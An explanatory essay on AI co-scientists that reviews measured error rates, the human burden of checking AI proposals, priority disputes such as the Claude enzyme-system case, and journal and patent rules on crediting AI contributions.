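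Testing many weak proposals also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. If a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses and 10 are true, it should expect 8 correct positives and 4.5 false ones, so about 36% of its positives would be wrong. If the same 10 true hypotheses are spread among 1,000, the expected false positives rise to 49.5, and about 86% of the positives would be wrong. The laboratory would have to repeat many more experiments to identify the same eight real effects.

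Mathematics is different because a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it this way takes little human effort. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and to understand the result. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can establish from a hypothesis alone that a drug will work in a patient.

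Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in its argument, because public spending on tests would make its products more useful. It develops Co-Scientist, is investing in automated laboratories, and lists wider access to AI agents first among its priorities for governments. But the essay is fairly frank about the products' faults. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, warns that a single invented claim deep in an output "can invalidate the whole thing". The company's interest is a better reason to examine its proposed remedies closely than to dismiss the problem.

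### Error rates in Kosmos reports

How much work checking takes depends on how often the systems are wrong. One of the few direct measurements of error rates concerns Kosmos, an AI co-scientist from Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spinout. Given a research goal and a dataset, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, then writes a report that cites a paper or a piece of analysis code for every statement.

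Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if their work gave a different result. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

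| Type of statement | Statements checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, which means explaining what the findings mean and so what a laboratory might do next. The evaluation included only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators found that it made claims that were too strong. The developers chose the three reports themselves and described them as representative. The figures date from November 2025, and a system built on newer models may do better.

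Kosmos typically returns three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, a total of 15 to 21 claims would be wrong, with nothing to show the reader which ones. To estimate how much work Kosmos saves, Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete a data analysis. On those assumptions, checking the 55 data statements by redoing a separate analysis for each would take roughly 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, though less if several statements shared an analysis.

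The citations help because a checker can go straight to the relevant paper or code, but checking still requires judgement. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that picking out the valuable discoveries takes people with deep expertise a lot of time, and that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

### Incomplete data and irrelevant references

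Even a correct analysis gives a wrong answer if it uses the wrong data. On Anthropic's website, Laura Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, describes a test of whether AI agents could collect the right virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a large public database. Her team wrote 120 realistic requests covering 40 pathogens. According to the preprint, *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), experts determined the correct number of records for each request by running it by hand on the database's website.

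Mean accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across the systems, and newer models did better. Even the best system was not accurate enough for the task, because a few missing records can change the conclusion. The same model also often gave substantially different answers to the same question. For one request about the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the correct total was 266 sequences. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, returned 106, then 15, then 5.

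Luebbert's team used each set to estimate when the outbreak's most recent common ancestor existed. The complete data gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, an error that any virologist would notice. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which is wrong because the model had missed the sequences from Guinea. Someone checking only whether the date was plausible would have accepted it.

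The team then gave the agents *gget virus*, a program that returns the same complete set of records every time it receives the same request. Accuracy rose above 90% for every agent and reached 99.7% for the best. The tool's developers ran this test, and they had designed the tool to reproduce the website that supplied the correct answers, so high scores were expected. The result is still useful for laboratories because checking a fixed tool once is much easier than checking an agent's improvised search every time. Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage without such tools, but points out that their improvised searches could remain slow, expensive and hard to audit.

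The University of Melbourne found errors when three medical research teams tried out an AI co-scientist. Keenan, who manages the programme, reports in *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* that a cancer genetics team received a clinically sound ranking of genes, but many of the references pointed to unrelated papers. The system also misapplied some established rules for judging genetic variants. Keenan gives no counts, so the error rate is unknown. The pilot does show that a sensible conclusion can come with irrelevant references, and a reader who agrees with the conclusion may have little reason to check them.

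Another Melbourne team asked the system to study proteins in amniotic fluid. The system's main claimed discovery was a mechanism by which cells sort proteins differently as pregnancy advances. The researchers found that this claim relied on a small number of samples and that there was a simpler explanation, which is that different fetal tissues probably contribute to the fluid at different times. Finding the problem required knowledge of the biology, because checking the references would not have exposed it.

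### How a small error spreads

An error does the most harm when later work depends on it. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (September 2026), Mukherjee reported on a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile system. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee uses the case to ask what happens when an agent bases its next decision on a wrong answer, which can affect the tools it calls and the evidence it uses.

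Other research suggests that agents seldom catch this kind of mistake. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a chemistry task in which some of the values that agents looked up were wrong. In the 702 cases where it was possible to tell, the agents used the wrong value 681 times (97%). They repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups, whereas on an arithmetic task three of the models reran between 41% and 70% of faulty calculations. A likely reason is that a model can redo simple arithmetic itself and notice a discrepancy, but has no independent way to work out the chemical values.

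The way agents pass on information makes this worse. Suppose an agent finds two conflicting measurements, chooses one, and gives only that number to another agent. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a later agent may notice that something looks odd, but it cannot recover the uncertainty behind the original choice. A simple remedy is to pass on the rejected measurement and the reason for rejecting it, though this gives people more to read.

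An error may become visible only long after it was made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures in general-purpose agents, including a collection of 88 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the symptom appeared a median of two-thirds of a run later. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) found that errors tended to start even earlier in science agents, with 68.1% of first errors occurring at the first use of a tool, though this may partly reflect how the test set up its tools. Both results are a reason to look closely at an agent's early assumptions and inputs as well as its final answer.

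Agents can also check their work in ways that cannot expose their errors. In one test from *OSWorld-Science* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct a molecule. It checked its structure by converting it into other chemical formats and recalculating the formula. The results agreed because every check started from the same reconstruction. The atoms and their connections were right, but their three-dimensional arrangement was wrong, which can change how a drug behaves. Comparing the structure with the original source could have exposed the error.

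Recent models have this weakness too. In *Crucible* (2026), a November test of 14 models on chemistry research tasks, the most common error in the analysis stage was giving the wrong isomer, a molecule with the right formula but its atoms in a different arrangement. *DrugCoding* (2026), from the same month, found that agents often chose the right software but gave it the wrong input, which accounted for 611 of the 1,040 failures by OpenAI's Codex on one set of drug-discovery tasks. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, but that system's most common failure was the same.

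Small error rates also add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 95% reliable, all five will be right only 77% of the time. *LatticeMind* (2026) makes a similar point about computer calculations of materials' properties. A pipeline that works 90% of the time would produce about 300 failures in a campaign of 3,000 calculations. Failures that crash are easy to find, but one that finishes and returns a believable number can lead a laboratory to make the wrong material.

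### Who does the checking

Software companies benefit when their systems produce more proposals, but other people do most of the checking. In the laboratory, this work falls mainly to the most experienced scientists, who already have little time. At Melbourne, researchers spent less time on analysis and more on defining goals and checking outputs. One team found the volume of results overwhelming at times, and another found it hard to decide what criteria the outputs should meet.

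This work also has to be repeated. According to *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026), He and colleagues reported that every upgrade of the language model behind ChatInvent, a drug-discovery system at AstraZeneca, required further validation. A laboratory that budgets for only one evaluation when it adopts a co-scientist will probably budget too little.

Journal and grant reviewers check the results later, often without pay. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that peer reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on journal papers in 2020. That was before AI agents, and there is little good evidence on how much time AI-written work has added since. Google DeepMind argues that AI-written work is putting more strain on peer review, but gives no figures. It points out that good writing no longer helps reviewers pick out good applications,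 and that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews may show whether applicants understand their own proposals, but they take more of the reviewers' time and can favour established scientists.

Human checking is also less reliable than it looks, because people tend to accept a machine's advice. The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Reading a scan is a quicker and more standardised task than judging a hypothesis, so these figures cannot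 be applied directly to research, but they suggest that expertise offers only partial protection.

Better systems may make this problem harder. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, O'Connell raises the concern that rare but critical flaws in drug manufacturing can slip through as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth statement will keep looking, but may stop if only one in five hundred is wrong. A laboratory can test for this by inserting a few known errors into the proposals staff review and recording how many they catch. It would have to tell staff about the test in advance and remove the errors before anyone acts on them.

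Junior scientists learn to recognise a bad result by searching the literature and analysing data. If agents do this work, a laboratory could eventually run short of people able to check the agents. Google DeepMind accepts that this could happen and suggests periods of training without AI, but it offers no data. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on colonoscopies at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The doctors were also experienced, so the study doesn't show whether trainees who work with AI acquire the skill in the first place.

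### The withdrawn MIT preprint

One paper appeared to measure how AI shifts scientists' work from having ideas to checking them. In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool introduced to 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of an unnamed US company. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The tool supposedly took over 57% of the work of generating ideas, leaving scientists to evaluate its suggestions. According to the preprint, the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while others wasted resources on false leads.

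The paper attracted wide press coverage and praise from leading economists. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It did not explain what its review had found, citing student privacy rules.

None of the paper's figures should be used as evidence, even those that seem plausible. Its central claim, that AI helps most when people are good at judging its suggestions, fits what the Melbourne teams experienced, and that fit probably helped the paper spread. The numbers were precise and the conclusion was what many readers expected, but the company was anonymous, so outsiders could not easily check whether the experiment had taken place. Without the preprint, the evidence on the verification burden consists mainly of small pilots, tests by developers and studies from other fields.

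### AI reviewers

The least expensive proposed remedy is to have AI check AI, which works best where there is a definite answer. *From Answers to States* (2026) tested a program that checks individual steps of chemical reasoning against fixed rules. On 300 sampled reasoning records, the program agreed with the majority view of three expert chemists on 87.4% of steps, while the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Most disagreements came in tasks with several valid solutions, such as planning how to make a molecule. Such a program can take over much of the routine checking, but it helps less with the choices that most need a chemist.

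Language models that review hypotheses have a weaker record. Co-Scientist's ordinary reviews barely separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents working through common chemistry research problems ignored evidence from their own experiments. A reviewer that did the same would be of little use for deciding whether a new result had undermined a hypothesis.

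Even a good AI reviewer would change the work of checking more than remove it. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In a report with 80 true claims and 20 false ones, it would flag 24 claims, 16 of them false. A scientist who read only those would skip about three-quarters of the checking and miss four false claims. That may be acceptable when choosing which cheap test to run first, but not when deciding whether to give a drug to a patient. A laboratory can estimate the number of missed errors by having people check a random sample of the claims the reviewer passed.

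### Automated laboratories

Robots can run many experiments at once and work overnight, so they produce more results per week. But they do little to shorten an experiment that depends on cells growing or a battery wearing out. Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are at an early stage.

Governments have begun to pay for automated laboratories. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. The UK has asked for ideas and already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Besides the cost of buildings and robots, there is the cost of maintaining the equipment, supplying it and interpreting what it produces. Interpretation can take much longer than the experiments. The argument over what A-Lab's robots had made in 17 days lasted more than two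 years.

Expensive equipment can also stand idle. Nick Edwards, chief executive of the AI company Potato, told Pharmaceutical Technology that laboratory robots had been hard to use and underused, and that AI agents have changed this. Edwards sells such agents, so his claim about their effect needs independent evidence. Before paying for a new automated laboratory, a funder could reasonably ask how many hours a week existing ones run.

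### Shared facilities and grants for testing

Most laboratories will never be able to afford their own robots. Google DeepMind therefore recommends that public research bodies rent out bench space and equipment time. It also recommends that governments build central facilities that outside scientists can apply to use, like those at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department's Genesis Mission is meant to connect these laboratories with universities and AI companies. Sharing equipment spreads its cost and gives smaller institutions a chance to test their ideas.

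Sharing equipment does not add capacity at a facility that is already full. If AI makes it easy to write a convincing application for equipment time, the committees that allocate it will have more to read, and the backlog will move to their review. A facility could limit the number of applications from each group, or require evidence that someone has checked the sources and rerun the analysis before it reserves a slot. These rules would take applicants some time, but much less than the facility would lose on a wasted experiment.

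Grants can also pay for tests directly. Google DeepMind gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its proposals in the laboratory. The company then bears part of the cost of checking its own product's proposals, which seems fair, but it can also influence which ones get tested. Public grants could cover a wider range of systems and include proposals from human scientists for comparison.

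Unless the total budget grows, every grant for testing an AI proposal takes money from other research. A funder can limit the loss by first paying a small sum to check the proposal's sources and analysis, then a larger sum for experiments only if the proposal passes this check. It could also pay to publish negative results, so that other laboratories do not spend time and money testing the same failed idea.

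## Credit for an idea that an AI proposed

Credit for a proposal that has passed its tests takes several forms, each with its own rules. Priority goes to whoever had a finding first, which scientists usually judge by who made it public first. Authorship is the right to be named as an author of the paper, under conditions that journals set. Inventorship is the right to be named on a patent as the person who devised the invention, and patent offices and courts decide who has it. A technician who analyses data and helps to write the paper can be an author without being an inventor. A scientist who had the idea years ago but never published it may get no formal credit.

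Priority is the hardest part of credit to judge when an AI co-scientist is involved, because the system may propose something that scientists have already found but not published. Co-Scientist did this in a deliberate test in 2025. In 2026, a biologist said Anthropic's Claude had done the same without anyone intending it.

### A mechanism that its discoverers had not yet published

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI carries the genes for its own shell but not for a tail. Most tails can attach to only a few kinds of bacteria, yet nearly identical cf-PICIs are found in different species. The team found that the shells can pick up tails from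 different phages, and that each kind of tail lets the cf-PICI enter different bacteria.

Before publishing this answer, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked the same mechanism first. Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*, which quotes the BBC's report, adds that the system offered other promising hypotheses. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that Google had said no.

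The debate since then has been about how much of the answer was already in the team's earlier papers. Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the team described how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails from outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it ignored a limit the researchers had assumed. Penadés told Le Page that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

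Putting the pieces together is still useful, since the specialists who wrote the 2023 paper did not do so immediately. But the test was easier than an open research problem, because the people who wrote the question already knew the answer and therefore which question was worth asking and which background mattered. The popular comparison between Co-Scientist's two days and the team's ten years is also misleading, because the team spent much of that decade on experiments, and Co-Scientist could build on those that had been published.

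Priority is clear in this case. Penadés's team had the idea first and had tested it, and Google has never claimed otherwise. But a rival laboratory that asked the same question might have received the same proposal, confirmed it quickly and published first, without copying anything. Penadés's team would then have had only its dated laboratory records to show that it was ahead.

### The enzyme system in viral DNA

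Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of phages. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool, and biologists first noticed it as a strange pattern of repeats. The phage system, which Anthropic calls ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), also has a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats are next to genes for a partner protein and a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

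Other scientists had already identified the enzyme, so the claim to novelty depends on the repeats and the partner gene. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) states that about 950 Claude agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that an infecting phage copies the repeats into short RNA molecules. Nobody yet knows what the system does or has shown that it can edit genes.

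Anthropic's accounts of how much its scientists contributed differ slightly. The company's announcement limits their involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the technical report describes a search "without human intervention", followed by a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's. People also chose a promising area for the agents to search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and that these enzymes often sit beside partner proteins and non-coding DNA.

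Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large phages that carry them. They had published none of this, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Recul reports that Mestre's private Claude account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems.

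Mestre claims less than some headlines suggest. He told CNN that Anthropic's result "is essentially the same finding" as his own. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and accepts that he can't show it did. In September he raised the possibility that Anthropic had used his information to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that his main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or been guided in part by his team's work. By October he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. The headline of elDiario.es' *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026), by contrast, says he suspects that the AI stole his ideas.

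Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It did not answer CNN's later request for comment. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, because his team had not published. If true, the other two mean that his chats could not have reached the result through training or through the team, but outsiders can't check them. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on the chats of consumer users who allowed it, so it would help if the company said which models and account types its denial covers.

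The public evidence fits independent discovery at least as well as a leak. The DNA sequences were in databases that anyone could search. Yoon and colleagues write that transcripts of the sessions show Claude noticing the repeats while it examined the DNA directly. This provides an ordinary explanation for the finding, though training could still have had some influence on which enzymes looked interesting. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If he is right, that weakens both Anthropic's claim to novelty and the suspicion that Claude must have got the idea from Mestre.

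Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who came first. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Neither Anthropic nor Mestre's team has yet shown publicly that it made a discovery by that standard. Priority usually goes to the first public report, so Anthropic has priority for describing the repeats and the partner gene unless someone finds an earlier publication. If Mestre's team can show with dated files that it knew of them earlier, it deserves acknowledgement for independent work.

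Journals can make such collisions less damaging. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has let scientists submit a study within six months of a rival's publication without treating it as less novel. Laboratories can also protect themselves before they publish by using accounts whose contracts forbid training on their data, and by depositing a cryptographic hash of a manuscript with an independent timestamping service. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes, so it can show that the manuscript existed on a certain date without revealing its contents.

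### Whether novelty checks find the right earlier work

An automated novelty check, like the one in Co-Scientist, can prevent some disputes over priority, but only if it finds the right paper and correctly describes what that paper contributed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing novelty checks and their own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 proposals. They used a language model to rewrite recent machine-learning papers as research proposals, which a good check should recognise as old. The lightest of the four levels of disguise changed only the voice, and the heaviest started from a different theory. The team also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should let through, because they contained something researchers later published.

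The existing checks that rejected the most old ideas also tended to reject the most ideas that later turned out to be new. ClaimNov did better by splitting each proposal into separate claims and comparing each one with earlier claims of the same kind. It rejected 367 of 380 disguised papers and named the correct source for 366 of them, while wrongly rejecting only 1.5% of the later-published ideas. The team also inserted one old contribution into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov kept 91 of the proposals, compared with 76 for the best existing check. This matters because most good research combines old parts with new ones, and a laboratory usually needs to know which part to credit to someone else, not whether to discard the whole idea.

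These results come from ClaimNov's developers and concern machine learning, where recent papers are mostly free to read. The test of disguised papers was also easier than a real search, because each check received a list of at most 20 papers that included the source and only had to recognise it. If a laboratory's search found the source only half the time, even ClaimNov would catch only about half of the old ideas. Liu and colleagues did not test Co-Scientist's own novelty review.

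Finding the right paper doesn't guarantee that an AI will credit it. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models write proposals after giving them an excerpt from an earlier paper that had already established the proposal's central contribution. Human annotators examined 175 of the proposals and found that 137 acknowledged the earlier paper's relevance, but only 61 correctly credited it with the contribution. A proposal could cite the paper and still present its method as its own.

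In some proposals, the models moved the claim of novelty to another detail. The annotators found 71 such details, and the same earlier paper already covered 37 of them. Overall, showing the models the paper did not clearly reduce unsupported claims of novelty. Du and colleagues then tested several ways of correcting the text on 240 proposals that needed it. A model revising its own work without the paper succeeded 11.7% of the time. With the paper and a note of what it had established, the success rate was 39.1%. A step-by-step procedure that first matched each claim to a passage in the paper succeeded 72.2% of the time.

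A scientist who receives a proposal should therefore read the two or three closest papers and check what each had already shown, because a citation alone is not enough. Even this would not have helped in either of the disputes above, since a search cannot find a result that exists only in someone's private files. A novelty check can establish only that an idea is missing from the papers searched.

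### Who may sign the paper

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many biomedical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must meet all of them:

1. Make a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or revise it critically for important intellectual content.
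3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

An AI co-scientist could plausibly meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but it can't meaningfully meet the last two. It can generate a statement approving a manuscript, but nobody could hold it to that approval. Since 2023, the ICMJE has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

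The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position in February 2023. It added that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Both bodies allow scientists to use AI but require them to disclose it. COPE asks authors to state which tool they used, and how, in the methods section or a similar one. Human authors remain responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts that software produced.

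Behind these rules is a view of what authorship is for. A byline tells readers whom to question about a result, and it gives the people on it a reason to be careful, because their reputations and jobs may suffer if the work is wrong. A language model has neither a reputation nor a job to lose, and its developer may withdraw it before anyone finds the error. Readers can question a later version of the model, but that version may know nothing about the project. (What the human authors must do if an error comes to light is a matter for the next section.)

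The rules also limit the credit people can claim. A laboratory head who only approved the purchase of Co-Scientist has not contributed enough to be an author. Someone who pasted a finished proposal into a manuscript without understanding it doesn't qualify either, because that person can't answer for it. The oncologists who chose leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's list made a real contribution to the study's design, and could become authors by helping to revise the paper, approving it and accepting responsibility for it.

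Anthropic followed the usual convention in its own paper by listing six people and no AI as authors. Yoon and colleagues write in their abstract that Claude identified the ART family, and the company credits Claude in the headline of its announcement, but it leaves responsibility with the human authors. This division is sensible as long as the paper also makes clear who did what.

### The case for naming the software

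The opposing view is that credit should follow contribution. If software supplied the central idea, leaving the software off the byline gives people credit for something they did not do. It can also mislead anyone who uses a scientist's publication list to judge how good they are at having ideas. On this view, the rules confuse who caused the result with who is accountable for it.

Researchers have credited machines before. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has for decades listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robotic system that King's team built to study yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments, and revised its estimates of which hypotheses were true. In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference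 required an AI system to be the first author of every paper.

Supporters can also point out that journals don't apply the test of responsibility evenly. Journals publish papers by scientists who died before the final version was ready, and physics papers can have thousands of authors, few of whom could explain the whole analysis. But the scientists who died could have accepted responsibility while they were alive, and their co-authors can say what they did. Each member of a large collaboration can still answer for a part of the paper. A language model couldn't answer for any part in this sense.

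The better argument is for separating credit from responsibility. In 1997, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that papers should replace authors with contributors, whose specific work the paper describes, and guarantors, who vouch for the whole. Many journals now publish contribution statements based on CRediT, a list of 14 roles that includes conceptualisation, data analysis and writing. A similar statement could record that Co-Scientist proposed a hypothesis, a named clinician selected it and a named biologist tested it. Readers would learn where the idea came from, and a person would still be responsible.

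Listing the AI as an author would add little to such a statement. Credit helps people get jobs, grants and promotion, which software doesn't need. The developer would benefit most, because a list of papers "by" its product is good advertising. Human authors could also find it convenient to share the blame with a co-author that can't be questioned. Leaving the software out of the paper altogether would be worse, because readers couldn't tell that an AI proposed the idea.

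### AI identifiers and provenance records

To credit software accurately, a paper has to identify it. "Claude" or "Co-Scientist" is too vague, because developers often replace the underlying models, so the same name can cover very different systems. Scientists have ORCID numbers, which distinguish people with similar names. For software, a working group of the scholarly communication organisation FORCE11 recommended in 2016 that citations include a persistent identifier and the specific version used. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that individual running copies of an AI system should also have identifiers, which could link to information such as their safety tests and past incidents.

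An identifier for each running copy is more useful for research than one for each product, because two copies of the same model can behave differently if only one has a search tool or if their instructions differ. For example, the 949 sessions in Anthropic's search would need separate labels before anyone could trace which one first flagged the repeats. An identifier only shows which system a laboratory used, so readers also need a provenance record to find out what the system contributed.

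In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. PROV links each thing, such as a dataset or a hypothesis, to the activity that produced it and to the person or software involved. It can also record that a program acted on behalf of a person, so a laboratory can describe an AI agent's work in a standard form and still name the person accountable for it. King argues that developers of AI scientists must build in complete provenance and accountability from the start.

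A useful record need not be complicated. The following items would cover most disputes over credit:

| What to record | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| The research goal and any files supplied with it | How much of the answer the scientist gave away |
| The system, model version, tools and date | Whether the model could have learned of earlier work |
| The sources it retrieved and its unedited output | What the system proposed, and what it drew on |
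| Each choice or change a person made, with the reason | Who qualifies as an author or inventor |
| The experimental results, with dates | When someone first knew that the idea worked |

In the Penadés case, the first item matters most because it shows that the material supplied included the team's 2023 paper. In the enzyme case, the exact wording of the initial prompt would be especially informative, because a request to look for anything unusual near reverse transcriptases leaves the software much more to work out than a request to look for repeats in large phages. Mestre's records could be equally useful, since an independent expert could compare his dated analyses with Anthropic's sequences, in confidence if necessary.

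Provenance records show what someone typed, but not what that person was already thinking. Laboratories may not want to reveal the failed ideas or confidential data in these records, and someone could edit a log after a dispute began. Recording a hash of the log with an outside service each week would make later changes detectable. Scientists should also write down their own ideas before they start a run, because afterwards they may find it hard to remember which ideas were theirs.

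### Conception and the DABUS rulings

Patent law treats inventorship more strictly than journals treat authorship. In the United States, inventorship depends on conception, which courts define as forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be specific enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A general aim, such as curing leukaemia by blocking a certain protein, is not enough.

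Testing an idea is also different from conceiving it. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a US appeals court ruled on a patent dispute over the HIV drug AZT. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had decided that AZT might treat the infection and had sent it to government researchers for testing. The court held that, for most of the disputed patents, the company's scientists had completed the conception before the results came back, because they did not need to know that the drug would work. Confirming the idea did not make the government researchers co-inventors of those patents.

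These rules assume that the idea forms in a human mind. Stephen Thaler, a US computer scientist, challenged this assumption by filing patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. Almost every authority that examined the question rejected the applications:

| Authority | Decision |
|---|---|
| European Patent Office, Board of Appeal (2021) | An inventor must be a person with legal capacity |
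| Full Federal Court of Australia (2022) | Only a natural person can be an inventor; this reversed a 2021 ruling for Thaler |
| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2022) | An inventor must be a human being |
| UK Supreme Court (2023) | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to apply |
| German Federal Court of Justice (2024) | Only a natural person can be an inventor, but Thaler could name himself and mention DABUS |

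South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application meets the substantive requirements for a patent, so the grant is a weak precedent.

Thaler insisted that DABUS had made the inventions without a human inventor, so the courts mostly didn't need to decide how much a person using AI must contribute to count as an inventor. The US court said that it was not ruling on inventions people make with AI assistance. The UK Supreme Court noted that Thaler had not claimed to be the inventor himself, with DABUS as his tool. The rulings therefore establish that an AI system can't be the named inventor, but they don't settle whether a scientist who used one can be.

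### The US guidance of November 2025

The US Patent and Trademark Office first addressed this question in guidance of February 2024. It required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claim, meaning each numbered statement of what the patent covers. Examiners were to judge significance using the *Pannu* factors, a test that courts had developed for disputes between human co-inventors. Under that guidance, someone who only gave an AI system a problem and recognised that its answer was useful would generally not have qualified as an inventor.

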